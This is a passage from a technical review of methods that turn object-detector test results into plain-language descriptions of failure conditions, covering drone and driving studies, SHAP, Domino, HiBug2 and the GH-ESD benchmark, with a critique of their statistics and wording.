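| 1 | close; seen from the front right; high sun; sun at the front right | 1.0 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 2 | close; medium camera angle; seen from the right; low sun; sun at the right | 1.0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 4 | close; medium camera angle; seen from the right; medium sun | 1.0 | 0.014 | 0.2 |
| 5 | the conditions of rank 4, with the sun at the front left | 1.0 | 0.004 | 0 |
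| 10 | close; medium camera angle; seen from the right; low sun; sun at the back | 1.0 | 0.002 | 0 |

All ten sentences mention the height of the sun and nine also mention its direction, although the plots show that the sun hardly matters. The sentences ranked 5 to 9 repeat the fourth with a different sun direction each time, covering five of the six directions the program can describe. An engineer who took the list literally might order new training images with the sun at the front left. Adding an irrelevant condition to a true sentence normally leaves it true, and because the weight for simplicity is 0, the longer sentence is not ranked lower for its length.

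The list also leaves out the largest weakness shown in the plots, which is in the overhead view. Nine of the ten sentences name a medium camera angle, and the top one names no camera angle. All ten have the maximum score of 1.0, so they can't be ranked by score against each other or against any other sentence that reached 1.0. Sentences about the overhead view may have scored slightly lower, or they may have tied and been left out because of the order in which the program listed ties. Alvey and colleagues tuned the program for a user who wants to find failures, but in either case that user would not have read about the largest one.

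There is little evidence for each sentence. If each supporting image counts in full, a focus of 0.002 corresponds to about 50 of the 23,760 images, and 0.014 to about 330. Those images are also very similar, since they show the same four characters on the same spot from nearly the same side.

A small weight on simplicity would probably have helped. With both weights at 1, the plain sentence "many low-confidence detections at close range" would outrank all ten if its truth value was above about 0.68. Alvey and colleagues don't report its truth value, but the plots suggest it was high.

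They checked the top sentence against the plots and the membership functions and concluded that it was accurate. The plots can't really confirm it, because each one shows a single condition and the sentence combines four. The plots and the sentences also come from the same test results, so their agreement shows only that the program calculated correctly, not that the detector would fail the same way on new images.

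### Ten true sentences for a brochure

User B is the marketing designer looking for selling points. Five of this user's ten sentences, all beginning "many high-confidence detections", were:

| Rank | Conditions | Truth | Focus | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | far; low camera angle | 0.782 | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| 2 | far; medium camera angle | 0.732 | 0.131 | 0.334 |
| 4 | low camera angle | 0.576 | 0.128 | 0.311 |
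| 5 | far; low camera angle; seen from the front left | 0.952 | 0.018 | 0.307 |
| 10 | far | 0.514 | 0.178 | 0.289 |

These sentences are easier to read and have much more support, but they are one-sided. A buyer reading the list would get no hint that the detector does badly from overhead or close up.

The claim that the detector does well at long range has weaker support than it appears to. The simpler sentence about far distances has a truth value of only 0.514, and Alvey and colleagues, who call the top sentence accurate, also say that the detector performs relatively poorly at far distances. The two findings are compatible if a low camera angle helps the detector on some distant images, or if "far" includes distances not much beyond the one where it performs best. A reader of the brochure could not tell which explanation is right.

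Alvey and colleagues also describe User B as caring little about focus, which does not match the weight of 3 that fits the printed scores.

### Rewriting the lists with GPT-4

Because the ten sentences in each list overlap heavily, Alvey and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-4) to condense each list into one sentence without the redundancy. They used it only for wording, not for the analysis, because language models can invent explanations.

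For User A, GPT-4 reported "numerous low confidence detections at close standoff distances, with varied camera elevations", object directions and sun angles. Merging the sun angles was an improvement. But GPT-4 also replaced "many", which in the original stood for a share of the images, with "numerous", which suggests a count. "Varied camera elevations" is also misleading, because the only elevation on the list was medium. An engineer could easily think the new sentence covers the overhead view, which was not on the list.

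User B's sentence lost more in GPT-4's version, which says the detector "demonstrates high confidence in detecting objects at far standoff distances" with low and medium camera angles and from various sides. This version omits the word "many", so a statement that was true to degree 0.5 or 0.7 now reads as a general fact. It also lists views from the back and the left without limiting them to the medium camera angle, the only angle at which the original list described them favorably.

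Alvey and colleagues call the results "remarkably accurate and impressive", but they ran only one prompt per list and didn't measure the results. A newer model than GPT-4, given a stricter prompt, might keep the quantity words and print the scores, but it still couldn't restore a failure that the ranking had removed from the list before the rewriting.

User A and User B are invented, and no real engineer or buyer read any of the sentences. The journal published the peer reviews of Alvey and colleagues' article, in which the reviewers noted several gaps. One reviewer asked whether any measure existed for the accuracy and trustworthiness of the summaries. Another asked for more complex scenes and for photographs from real drones, with their noise and disturbances, and complained in the second round that the authors had ignored the request. The authors replied that they had made their edits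 in the previous round. The published article lists more varied scenes among its plans for future work.

### Failure rules from a driving game

In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (2019), Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues had earlier run a similar search on driving scenes and tested their findings on new images. They described road situations in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. A Scenic program can specify, for instance, that a car stands somewhere on a traffic island, 5 to 20 metres from the camera, at any time between 6:00 and 18:00. They rendered the scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and for each image they knew the weather, the time, and the model, colour, heading and position of every car.

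The detector, SqueezeDet, had learned from 10,000 images of the same game. Kim and colleagues marked its output on each new image as correct or incorrect using the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

An image counted as correct if its score was above 0.8. This threshold is strict for an image with one car, where a single false alarm lowers the score to 0.67, but with four cars the detector can miss one and still pass with 0.86. Kim and colleagues note that overlooking two of the four cars in one test situation could be dangerous, but an image in which the detector missed only one of those two would have counted as correct.

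For each of four situations, they rendered 950 images for finding rules and another 950 for testing them. They found the rules with decision trees and *anchors*. Decision trees split the images with a series of yes-or-no questions, while anchors starts from one image and looks for a short rule that nearly always goes with the same result. To check a failure rule, they added it to the Scenic program, rendered 500 new images that fitted it, and counted the errors.

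| Situation | Images with errors, all scenes | Images with errors, scenes that fit the rule | Main conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | closer than 8.84 m; one particular car model |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | nearer car within 11.3 m; after 7:30; any weather except "neutral" |
| Three cars merging, sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | before 8:00; "neutral" weather; heading of one car; colour of another |
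| Four cars, one cutting in | 10.4% | 57.3% | exact models of three cars; colour ranges for two |

Each rule raised the error rate on images not used in the search, which is better evidence than User A's truth values of 1.0. The junction figure comes from a variant that also used activity inside the network. The corresponding black-box figure is 41.8%. The other three figures are black-box results.

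However, the rules share some faults with the drone sentences. At the junction, the rule for *successful* detection has the same hours and weather as the rule for failure, so the two differ only in distance and car models. The rule for the four-car scene is very narrow. Kim and colleagues draw unspecified features uniformly at random, so roughly one scene in 180,000 would match all three car models and all the colour ranges. Yet they report that the rule covers 87% of the situation's feature space, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's wording. The new images show that the weakness exists, but a driver would hardly ever encounter it.

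The failure rules also missed most failures. When Kim and colleagues applied them to the 950 test images, recall was very low and in some cases zero. A rule can be correct for nearly every image it covers and still miss the great majority of the detector's errors.

Even in a simulation, the record of conditions may be incomplete. The game placed pedestrians near the camera, though the researchers had not asked for them and could not remove them. The detector often mistook these pedestrians for cars. Since the table had no column for pedestrians, no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why anchors did poorly at the junction.

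Their clearest finding was that, on the traffic island, the detector did well when the other car was more than about 11 metres away and badly when it was close, which they describe as counter-intuitive. This agrees with the drone study, in which a different detector, looking for a different target in a different game engine, also had trouble at close range.

### Real driving images and SHAP

Real footage can supply the conditions too, if the vehicle records enough about its surroundings. Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, used nuScenes, a public collection of images recorded in Boston and Singapore by a test car with six cameras. They compiled 22 conditions for each object. They took some, such as the time of day, directly from nuScenes and calculated others, such as distance, from the recorded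 positions. They then trained three detectors further on some nuScenes scenes and tested them on 36,000 images from other scenes.

For each condition, they grouped objects with similar values and compared recall across the groups, leaving out groups of 100 objects or fewer. The size of the object in the image mattered most. Recall rose from 0% for the smallest objects to almost 90% for large ones, and the detectors could only find objects of at least 200 to 400 pixels. Recall was about 20 percentage points lower for objects seen from the side than for those seen from the front or back. The detectors were roughly 10% more likely to find adults than children. The trends were the same for all three detectors.

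Recall on these real images fell again for the largest objects, which were so close that they filled the picture. Ponn and colleagues assume that the image then no longer shows the features by which the detector recognises the object. These results give some support to the close-range weakness found in the two simulations, but only for extremely close objects, because the detectors generally found nearby objects more often than distant ones.

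Ponn and colleagues next tested how well the conditions together could predict a miss. They trained a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict from 15 of the conditions, without the image, whether a detector would find an object. The forests were right for 81.4% to 84.8% of objects, depending on the detector. For the detector called RetinaNet, the figure was 82.6%, but always guessing "found" would have been right 69% of the time, because RetinaNet finds 69% of the objects. The forest predicted 73% of RetinaNet's misses, and 72% of the misses it predicted were real. Such warnings could be useful to an operator, although more than a quarter of them would be false.

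To explain single predictions they used SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs. It starts from the model's average output, the baseline, and gives each input a contribution, so that the baseline and all the contributions add up to the prediction. Because the effect of one input can depend on which others the model already has, SHAP averages over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

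φ_f = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! ÷ N! ] · [ M(S ∪ f) − M(S) ]

Here φ_f is the contribution of input f, N is the number of inputs, M is the model's output, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain f.

Ponn and colleagues illustrate the method with a car at 30 metres, a baseline of 0.63 and a prediction of 0.70. Suppose the model would predict 0.78 given only that the object is a car, and 0.57 given only the distance (both figures are invented). Adding the class first raises the prediction by 0.15, and adding it after the distance raises it by 0.13, so the class contributes 0.14 on average. The distance contributes −0.06 if added first and −0.08 if added second, an average of −0.07. The baseline and the two contributions sum to the prediction, 0.63 + 0.14 − 0.07 = 0.70.

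In their real example, the forest gave a pedestrian a score of 0.60, slightly below the baseline of 0.63. The score rose because the person was close and entirely within the picture. It fell because the person looked small in the image and was a pedestrian. RetinaNet did find this pedestrian. A program could easily turn these contributions into a sentence such as "likely to be found, but small". That sentence would describe one object, whereas a performance statement describes a group.

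However, SHAP explains the forest, which only approximates the detector. For the 17% of objects on which the two disagree, SHAP explains a result that the detector did not produce. The choice of measure also affects which condition looks most important. Comparing the best group with the worst puts size in the image first, but averaging the SHAP contributions over 1,000 objects puts occlusion and object class first, so a company could truthfully call either size or one of the other two the main influence on its detector.

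Real footage contains only the conditions the car happened to encounter. Glare had little influence in these results, which Ponn and colleagues attribute to the lack of images with very strong glare. Conditions also overlap in real traffic. The researchers dropped seven of the 22 conditions from the forest because the others largely predicted them, and they warn that the remaining overlap makes each condition's contribution uncertain. This kind of table also records conditions only for real objects, so it can produce sentences about misses but not about false alarms, which correspond to no object.

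### The same flights, filmed and rendered

The easiest way to test whether a rendered image can stand in for a photograph is to compare pairs that show the same thing. Krump and Stütz (2023), in *Deep Learning Based Vehicle Detection on Real and Synthetic Aerial Images*, made such pairs for vehicles seen from a drone. They took 4,516 photographs of three parked vehicles at four locations during 91 flights over a test site near Munich. They had built a virtual model of the site and used the drone's logged positions to render a copy of every photograph, matching the season, clouds and shadows.

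They trained several versions of YOLOv3, a common detector. A version trained on real photographs from a public collection did about equally well on real and rendered test images, and usually a little better on the rendered ones. This is encouraging for the drone study by Alvey and colleagues, which also used rendered scenes to test a detector trained on photographs. However, the result covers only vehicles and average precision, and similar averages could hide differences under particular conditions.

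The version trained only on rendered images, by contrast, reached an average precision of 76% on photographs from the test site, which its training images had depicted, but only 12.5% on photographs of busy city streets from the public collection. Krump and Stütz distinguish a *content gap*, where the images show different things, from an *appearance gap*, where they show the same thing but look different. Both sets here are real photographs, and the difference of about 64 percentage points between their scores comes from content. Imperfect rendering could have lowered the score on the test-site photographs by at most 24 points, from 100% to 76%.

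Krump and Stütz also trained decision trees on numerical descriptions of the images, such as colour, noise and sharpness. One tree distinguished photographs from their rendered copies with an F1 score of 0.996, mainly because the copies had too little noise and different colours. Another tree separated correct detections from false alarms and misses with a score of 0.968. Noise had little or no importance in this second tree, but the dominant colours and the location of the photograph mattered. An obvious difference between a rendered image and a photograph may therefore not affect the detector.

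Unlike the drone study and Ponn and colleagues, they found no influence of flight height, viewing angle or vehicle orientation. This is probably because their rendered training images covered those heights and angles systematically, so no view was unfamiliar to the detector. That explanation would fit Alvey and colleagues' guess that their own detector failed at close range because it lacked close-up training images. The decision tree that separates correct from incorrect detections is ten levels deep and uses measures such as the components of a colour descriptor. It predicts errors well but is too complicated to serve as advice for a drone operator.

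### Do simulated failures carry over to real images?

*3DB* (2021) describes a tool for finding the weaknesses of vision models in rendered scenes. One of the tool's design principles is that the failures it finds should also occur in the physical world. Alvey and colleagues did not test whether the failures of their detector of people in drone images also occur in real images. They suspect that its poor results at close range come from a shortage of close-up training images, but the rendering could also be the cause. An artificial face or sleeve hardly shows at 53 metres, where a person appears small, but fills many pixels at close range. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, lists object appearance, sensor characteristics and background complexity among the causes of the gap between synthetic and real results. All three could differ between the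 desert scene and a real search.

Researchers have tested whether individual findings from rendered images also hold in real ones, with some success. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) compares how strongly results depend on one car hiding part of another in rendered scenes and in real photographs. The rank correlation averaged 0.91, where 1 would mean that both kinds of image put the cases in exactly the same order, but this doesn't show that the effects were equally large. The real images were also partly artificial, because the researchers had cut cars out of photographs and placed one over another. They explain that no collection of real scenes matched their simulated conditions closely enough for a direct comparison.

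*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) recreated 53 rendered scenes inside a real vehicle and gave both versions to a system that describes what it sees in the car. The results agreed in 89% of the comparisons. In one kind of mismatch, the system overlooked a black belt in the simulation because the colours around it were similar. The 89% includes cases where the system was right both times and cases where it was wrong both times, so if a system is usually right, agreement can be high even when few of its failures match. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the system fails on 7 simulated scenes and 8 real ones, with only 2 failures in common. Agreement would still be 89%, but five of the seven simulated failures would not recur in reality. Anyone who wants to publish warnings needs to know the share of simulated failures that recur in reality, which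 the overall agreement doesn't show.

How well a simulator predicts failures on real images will also depend on the detector. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) pairs real driving images with rendered copies from the same viewpoint and evaluates the simulation separately for each fixed perception system. Krump and Stütz's results support this approach, since their detector trained on photographs worked on both kinds of image and the one trained on renderings did not. A simulator that reliably predicts one detector's failures may give misleading results for the next version.

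Photographs suitable for checking the drone findings already existed when Alvey and colleagues published. In *Archangel*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2022) released real and synthetic drone images of people taken under similar conditions, with the drone's position and the person's pose recorded for each. According to *UAV-Sim* (2023), the drone that took the real images circled people who were standing, kneeling or lying down, at heights and circle radii from 15 to 50 metres. The distance to the person therefore ranges from about 21 to 71 metres, which would allow a test of the claimed peak at 53 metres and the decline on either side. The steepest view is about 73 degrees below the horizontal, so these images could not settle the claim about the view from directly overhead. Testing that claim would require flying a drone over a few volunteers, at several heights and on more than one kind of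 ground, and counting how many the detector finds.

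## Tests in which the failure conditions must be discovered from the images

When photographs come with no record of their conditions, a program has to identify those conditions from the images before it can describe where a detector fails. Researchers use the term *error slice* for a group of images or objects that share a describable condition and on which the model errs more than usual. Some programs look for error slices by grouping similar images and then naming each group. Others tag every image and search the combinations of tags, and still others write suspected failures as sentences and test each one. All three kinds of program have found real weaknesses, but they also produce descriptions that are wrong or true only by chance.

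### Conditions supplied by people

Nushi and colleagues relied on people for the conditions. They applied Pandora, their set of tools for explaining failures, to a system that captions photographs. For each of 1,000 photographs, online workers corrected the system's list of objects and activities and judged whether the caption would satisfy a visually impaired user. A program then grouped the photographs by the objects in them and fitted a decision tree to each group.

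The conditions for failure differed between kinds of picture. The workers accepted 58% of the captions overall, but 80% in a group of baseball pictures and 46% in a group showing men with phones, ties and hats. In the kitchen group, the tree showed that captions tended to fail when someone was standing. People preferred captions that named a more specific activity, such as cooking. The separate trees correctly predicted the workers' verdict for 76% of the photographs, compared with 60% for a single tree fitted to all of them.

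Nushi and colleagues also tried using the words the system had recognised, without the workers' corrections. The acceptance rate for "baseball" pictures fell from 80% to 63%, apparently because the system recognised baseball in pictures that had none. It also reported a cat in 20% of the photographs, when only 3.8% contained one. Later methods replace the workers with models, which makes it cheap enough to process thousands of images but can introduce mistakes of this kind.

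### Grouping the images and then naming the groups

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP in place of the workers. CLIP is a model that turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that an image and a phrase that fits it get similar embeddings. Domino embeds all the test images and sorts them into groups whose members have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction from the model under test, so that a group tends to contain one kind of mistake. To name a group, Domino averages its embeddings and subtracts the average for the group's most common class, which should stop it from naming a group of bird pictures "bird". It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

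Domino needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but it was designed for *classifiers*, which give one label to a whole image. Its tests used 1,235 cases with planted weaknesses, made from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. For example, one kind of object was rare in the training images, or many images of it had the wrong label. Domino found 36% of the groups of inputs affected by these weaknesses, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the right name for the group first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness, and in the top ten in about half.

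A developer who ran Domino and saw no worrying group would therefore have only weak evidence that none exists. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security. On photographs, CLIP embeddings beat purely visual embeddings by 9 percentage points when the errors were simulated, but the two did equally well when the errors came from a trained model.

FACTS, a later method, first makes the model rely more heavily on misleading cues, such as a background that usually goes with a class, and then groups the images on which it fails. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) notes that methods of this type can group images for reasons unrelated to the errors, because an embedding mixes everything in the picture. It gives "a photo of setup by banana" as an example of the confusing descriptions that result. The mixing matters more for detectors than for classifiers.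 If a detector finds eleven cars in a street scene and misses the twelfth behind a tree, an embedding of the whole scene may barely reflect the tree. VISLIX avoids part of this problem by grouping crops of single objects.

### A formal statement of the problem

Domino's names came at the end of the process, and its authors could check them only because they had planted the weaknesses. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, instead made the sentences the object of the search. They start with a set of images X, a model, and a long list S of candidate sentences such as "an image taken at night". For each sentence *s*, they average the model's performance over the images that *s* fits, written ω(s). A sentence describes a failure if this average is below the overall average by more than a margin β:

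S* = { s in S : ω(s) < ω(all images) − β }

A method should return exactly S*. In most of the experiments, the margin β is one fifth of the standard deviation of performance across images. If a model averages 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20, β is 0.04, and any sentence whose images average below 0.66 counts as a failure. This includes mild failures, so a user who wants only severe ones can raise β.

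Their own methods divide the images into easy and hard ones, usually by how confident the model is, so they can work without correct answers. They group the easy and the hard images separately with CLIP embeddings and choose three sentences for each hard group. Csurka and colleagues score the result in four ways:

- *Average hardness ratio*: the share of a group's sentences that belong to S*, averaged over the groups.
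- *Average coverage ratio*: the share of a group's images that its sentences fit, averaged in the same way.
- *True positive rate*: the share of S* that the method returned.
- *Jaccard index*: the number of sentences in both the output and S*, divided by the number in either.

Suppose S* contains 20 sentences and a method returns 30, of which 12 are in S*. The true positive rate is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%, but the Jaccard index is only 12 ÷ 38 = 32%, because its denominator also includes the 18 wrong sentences.

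The tests covered classifiers and a *segmentation* model, which labels every pixel of an image, but not a detector. The segmentation model was trained on images of European streets in clear daylight and tested on three harder collections of street scenes. The simplest method, which picks the sentences closest to each hard group, had the best coverage. But on images from India it returned sentences such as "with vehicle on the road", which fit many images and had no connection with failure.

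One remedy is to contrast each hard group of images with the most similar easy group and keep only what differs. This helped on some collections but also removed correct answers. On a collection with night, fog, rain and snow, the contrasting methods dropped "taken at night", which was a failure condition, because the nearest easy group also contained night images. They kept "taken in a foggy weather", which described the images correctly but fell just short of the margin required to count as a failure condition. No method was best on all three collections.

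The correct answers in this test are uncertain. Where the images had no suitable labels, Csurka and colleagues used two models to check whether each sentence fitted each image, and counted a match only when both models found one. When checked against human labels on one collection, this procedure accepted 38% of the true pairs of image and sentence and 9.5% of the false ones. At those rates, for a condition present in 50 of 1,000 images, it would pick out about 19 of the 50, along with about 90 images that do not show the condition. The performance reported for that condition would then come mostly from the wrong images. The problem is smaller for common conditions and absent from their tests on NICO++, whose photographs come with labels for the setting.

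Their methods also can't return a sentence that isn't in S. For the street scenes, they wrote 148 sentences by hand. A language model produced 1,016, but some were of little use, such as "pajama weather", and many repeated each other, including several poetic ways of saying it was night.

### Tagging the images and searching the tags

HiBug and its successor HiBug2 first build the missing table of conditions by using a model to fill in a set of columns for every image. They then search the table much as the drone study searched its own. Every group consists of images with the same tags, so those tags describe the group. Chen and colleagues found that HiBug's columns mostly described the object itself, such as its colour or make. For HiBug2 they therefore asked GPT for properties of the object, the background and the image as a whole. They also showed it pairs of images and asked what distinguished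 them. For a picture of a van, the resulting tags include "object color: white", "object visibility: fully visible" and "background clutter: high".

HiBug2 then builds combinations one tag at a time. Like Apriori, it drops any combination with too few images (here, fewer than ten), along with every longer combination that contains it. Chen and colleagues report that their search was about 510 times faster than checking every combination of four tags. Finally, HiBug2 removes any group on which the model does better than on the same group with one tag fewer. This step would have shortened User A's list in the drone study, where the sentences included irrelevant sun directions.

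HiBug2 searched the results of four detectors on KITTI, a public collection of driving images, for combinations of three tags on which the average IoU was at least 0.2 below normal. It found 4,808 such groups for YOLOv8 and between 2,014 and 2,918 for each of the others. That is too many descriptions for a person to read, so ranking the groups matters as much as finding them.

The worst tenth of the groups was also much the same for every detector, with an average overlap of 86%, compared with 31% for three image classifiers. Chen and colleagues take the high overlap among detectors to mean that some conditions are hard for all of them. A list of conditions that are hard for two detectors would do little to help a buyer choose between them.

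GPT sometimes assigns the wrong tag. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags normally leave a group's average unchanged, which is reasonable for a group of 500 images but not for a group of ten. Suppose the overall average IoU is 0.75, so a group counts as a weakness only if it averages below 0.55, and images with a real weakness average 0.52. If two of the ten images are wrongly tagged and average 0.75, the group's average rises to about 0.57 and the program misses the weakness.

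### How many of the sentences are luck?

A detector can also appear to do badly on a small group of images by chance. Suppose a program tests 1,000 conditions that don't affect the detector, and reports a condition whenever chance alone would produce a result at least this strong less than 5% of the time. It will report about 50 of them. If it also tests 100 conditions that do matter and recognises 80, it will print about 130 sentences, and about 38% of them will describe conditions that don't affect the detector.

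HiBug2 uses a fixed gap of 0.2 in average IoU instead of a 5% significance test, so its risk of flagging a harmless group depends on the group's size. If the IoU varies between objects with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 175 in every 10,000 harmless groups of ten would fall at least 0.2 below normal by chance and count as error slices. For groups of 40, the chance is only about one in 80,000. A developer reading HiBug2's output should therefore look at a group's size before its average, and check any group of ten on fresh images.

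The usual correction for testing many conditions is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It starts from a *p-value* for each condition, the probability of a result at least as strong if the condition made no difference. The program sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k, out of m, with k ÷ m × 5%. It then accepts every condition up to the last one that is within its limit. Here is an invented example with five conditions:

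| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted at a plain 5%? | Accepted after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 | no | no |

With 1,000 conditions, the smallest p-value has to be 0.00005 or less to pass on its own. The more conditions a program tries, the stronger the evidence it needs for each, so it helps to start with a short list of plausible ones. The procedure's guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or related only in certain ways, which may not be true here because combinations of tags overlap heavily.

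### One sentence about bicycles

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tests far fewer conditions but describes each one in a full sentence. The researchers argue that tags lose the relations between things. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded" don't record what is hiding the bicycle, whereas "bicycle partially occluded by a person" does. They later used that sentence for retraining a detector.

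The method first collects possible failure conditions in two ways. In the first, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a short description of the task, such as detecting bicycles, and lists situations in which a detector might miss a bicycle or mistake something else for one, without using any images. In the second, a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text as input, describes marked regions in a sample of the images. The language model then looks for properties that recur in the descriptions, such as "occlusion: by person, by car", and turns each into a sentence. Either method could produce the sentence about bicycles hidden by people.

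Next, the method measures how well the sentence fits each object. The program collects the objects that the detector found, those that it missed, and its false alarms. It gives the vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image and the coordinates of one object, and asks for a yes or no on whether the region matches the sentence. Before such a model answers, it assigns each possible word a number called a *logit*, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. The program reads off the logits for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a matching score between 0 and 1:

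score = e^(yes logit) ÷ ( e^(yes logit) + e^(no logit) )

If the logits for one bicycle are 4 for "yes" and 2 for "no", the score is 0.88. Equal logits would give 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking the model for a number directly, which scored 0.23 on part of their benchmark, and adding "not sure" as a possible answer, which scored 0.18. The logits scored 0.47 on the same part.

Finally, the program checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It keeps only the objects with scores above 0.5, sorts them by score, and slides a window along the list, fitting a straight line to the errors in each window. It accepts the sentence if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. Suppose the detector misses 20% of the bicycles with scores near 0.6, 30% near 0.7, 45% near 0.8 and 55% near 0.9, with equal numbers at each score. A line fitted to these figures rises by 12 percentage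 points for every 0.1 of score, which is a slope of 1.2, so the program accepts the sentence.

The trend test assumes that if the model had hallucinated the match, higher scores would not go with more errors. But the score measures the model's confidence that the sentence fits, not how much of the bicycle is hidden. Some conditions are obvious whenever they are present. If the model gave every closed umbrella a score near 0.98 and the detector missed 60% of them, the scores would vary too little to show a trend, and the test could reject a severe weakness. Dropping scores below 0.5 also removes the unobstructed bicycles, which would be the natural comparison.

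Keeping only the steepest window can also produce false discoveries. The program discards windows with fewer than five objects, but if a detector missed 30% of bicycles regardless of their score, a window of five with evenly spaced scores would have about a one in three chance of a slope above 0.2. With several windows to choose from, a condition that doesn't affect the detector could easily pass, though larger windows make this less likely.

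Zhang and colleagues provide a safer version that requires a strong rank correlation between score and error and a p-value below 0.05. They report that its results remained stable after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It did about as well as the slope test at telling right sentences from wrong ones, with an F1 score of 0.78 against 0.77. Both did only slightly better than a plain cut-off on the error rate, which the slope test beat by 3.7% on average.

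### A benchmark with 21 known failures

To score the method, Zhang and colleagues built GESD, a benchmark with human descriptions of model failures, from 12,116 images in COCO (a collection of everyday scenes), KITTI and a public set of faces. They ran four detectors and a segmentation model on the images and pooled the errors. Three experienced researchers studied these errors and defined 21 failures for detection, such as "closed umbrella missed", and another 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which objects belonged to which failure and correcting their outlines.

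The main measure, *Precision@10*, takes the best-fitting group a method produced for each failure the experts defined and counts how many of that group's ten top-ranked objects belong to the experts' group. The scores below are averages over the detection failures. Zhang and colleagues ran HiBug2 both with a newer GPT model than the original used and with the Gemini model that their own method uses.

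| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug, adapted | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with GPT | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

FACTS scored low partly because the adaptation marked a whole image as wrong if a single box in it was wrong. The comparison with HiBug2 is fairer. GH-ESD has almost no lead over HiBug2 in the top five but a clear one in the top twenty. The averages are still imprecise because they cover only 21 failures. GH-ESD's scores for individual failures range from 0.2 to 1.0, so its average has a margin of error of about 0.10 in either direction, which is as large as its lead in the top ten.

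Zhang and colleagues also compared the wording of the sentences with the experts' definitions. GH-ESD produced 102 sentences, of which 74% matched one of the failures the experts had defined (precision), and together they covered 90% of those failures (recall). HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 71%.

However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had proposed GH-ESD's sentences, also judged whether two descriptions matched. It may have been more likely to match sentences in its own style than HiBug2's strings of tags. Human judges, or at least a model from another company, would have been better. Precision@10 does not have this problem because it relies on the annotators' decisions.

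### What a high score can hide

Precision@10 measures whether a sentence leads to the right objects, even if its wording is wrong. The supplement to *GH-ESD* lists the best sentence for each failure, and some are a poor description of what the experts found:

| Failure defined by the experts | Best GH-ESD sentence | Correct objects in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dumpster mistaken for a truck | Dumpsters or large bins that look like a truck | 10 |
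| Person in a car missed | Out-of-focus person | 9 |
| Bicycle seen from the front or back, with someone riding or pushing it | Bicycle partially occluded by a person | 8 |
| Closed umbrella missed | Closed umbrella | 6 |
| Car with open doors mistaken for a truck | Freight cars that look like a truck | 4 |
| Stroller mistaken for a bicycle | Folding bicycle | 2 |

An engineer who read "out-of-focus person" might buy a better lens, although the detector's problem was people inside cars. The sentence about bicycles is closer to the experts' definition, since a rider seen from the front usually hides part of the bicycle. But it describes the obstruction rather than the viewing direction the experts named, so it would lead an engineer to collect different pictures. For example, a bicycle with a pedestrian standing in front of it fits the sentence but not the experts' definition.

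The benchmark's cleanup probably explains how a wrong sentence can score 9 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues replaced the detector's output with the correct answer for every object outside the defined failures, to avoid penalising methods for errors that weren't on the experts' list. As a result, people in cars are the only people the detectors still miss in the benchmark, so almost any sentence about missed people will lead to them.

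Replacing the other errors also makes the search easier than in practice. Suppose a detector misses 60% of bicycles in one group and 25% of the rest. After the replacement, it misses 60% of the group and none of the rest, so the group stands out far more. The simulated models in Domino's tests avoid this because they also make random errors outside the planted group. A method then has to separate a real pattern from ordinary errors, and false discoveries come from confusing the two.

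The replacement can also hide a real weakness. Zhang and colleagues say their trend test correctly rejected, for example, the sentence "very distant cars". But very distant cars look small, and Ponn and colleagues found on real driving images that detectors missed nearly all of the smallest objects. None of the 21 failures concerns distance or size, so the benchmark counts a distant car as found unless it belongs to another group, such as partly hidden cars. The test may therefore have rejected a real weakness of the detectors because the edited results did not contain it. For the same reason, some of HiBug2's "wrong" combinations may describe real weaknesses that the experts did not list.

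### Failures that nobody thought of

Most of GH-ESD's success came from what the language model already knew. Precision@10 was 0.62 with only the sentences the model proposed from the task description and 0.21 with only those drawn from the images. Using both sets raised it to 0.73. COCO and KITTI have been public for more than ten years, and people have written a great deal about what makes them difficult, so a language model may be worse at guessing a detector's failures with an unusual camera or in an unfamiliar place.

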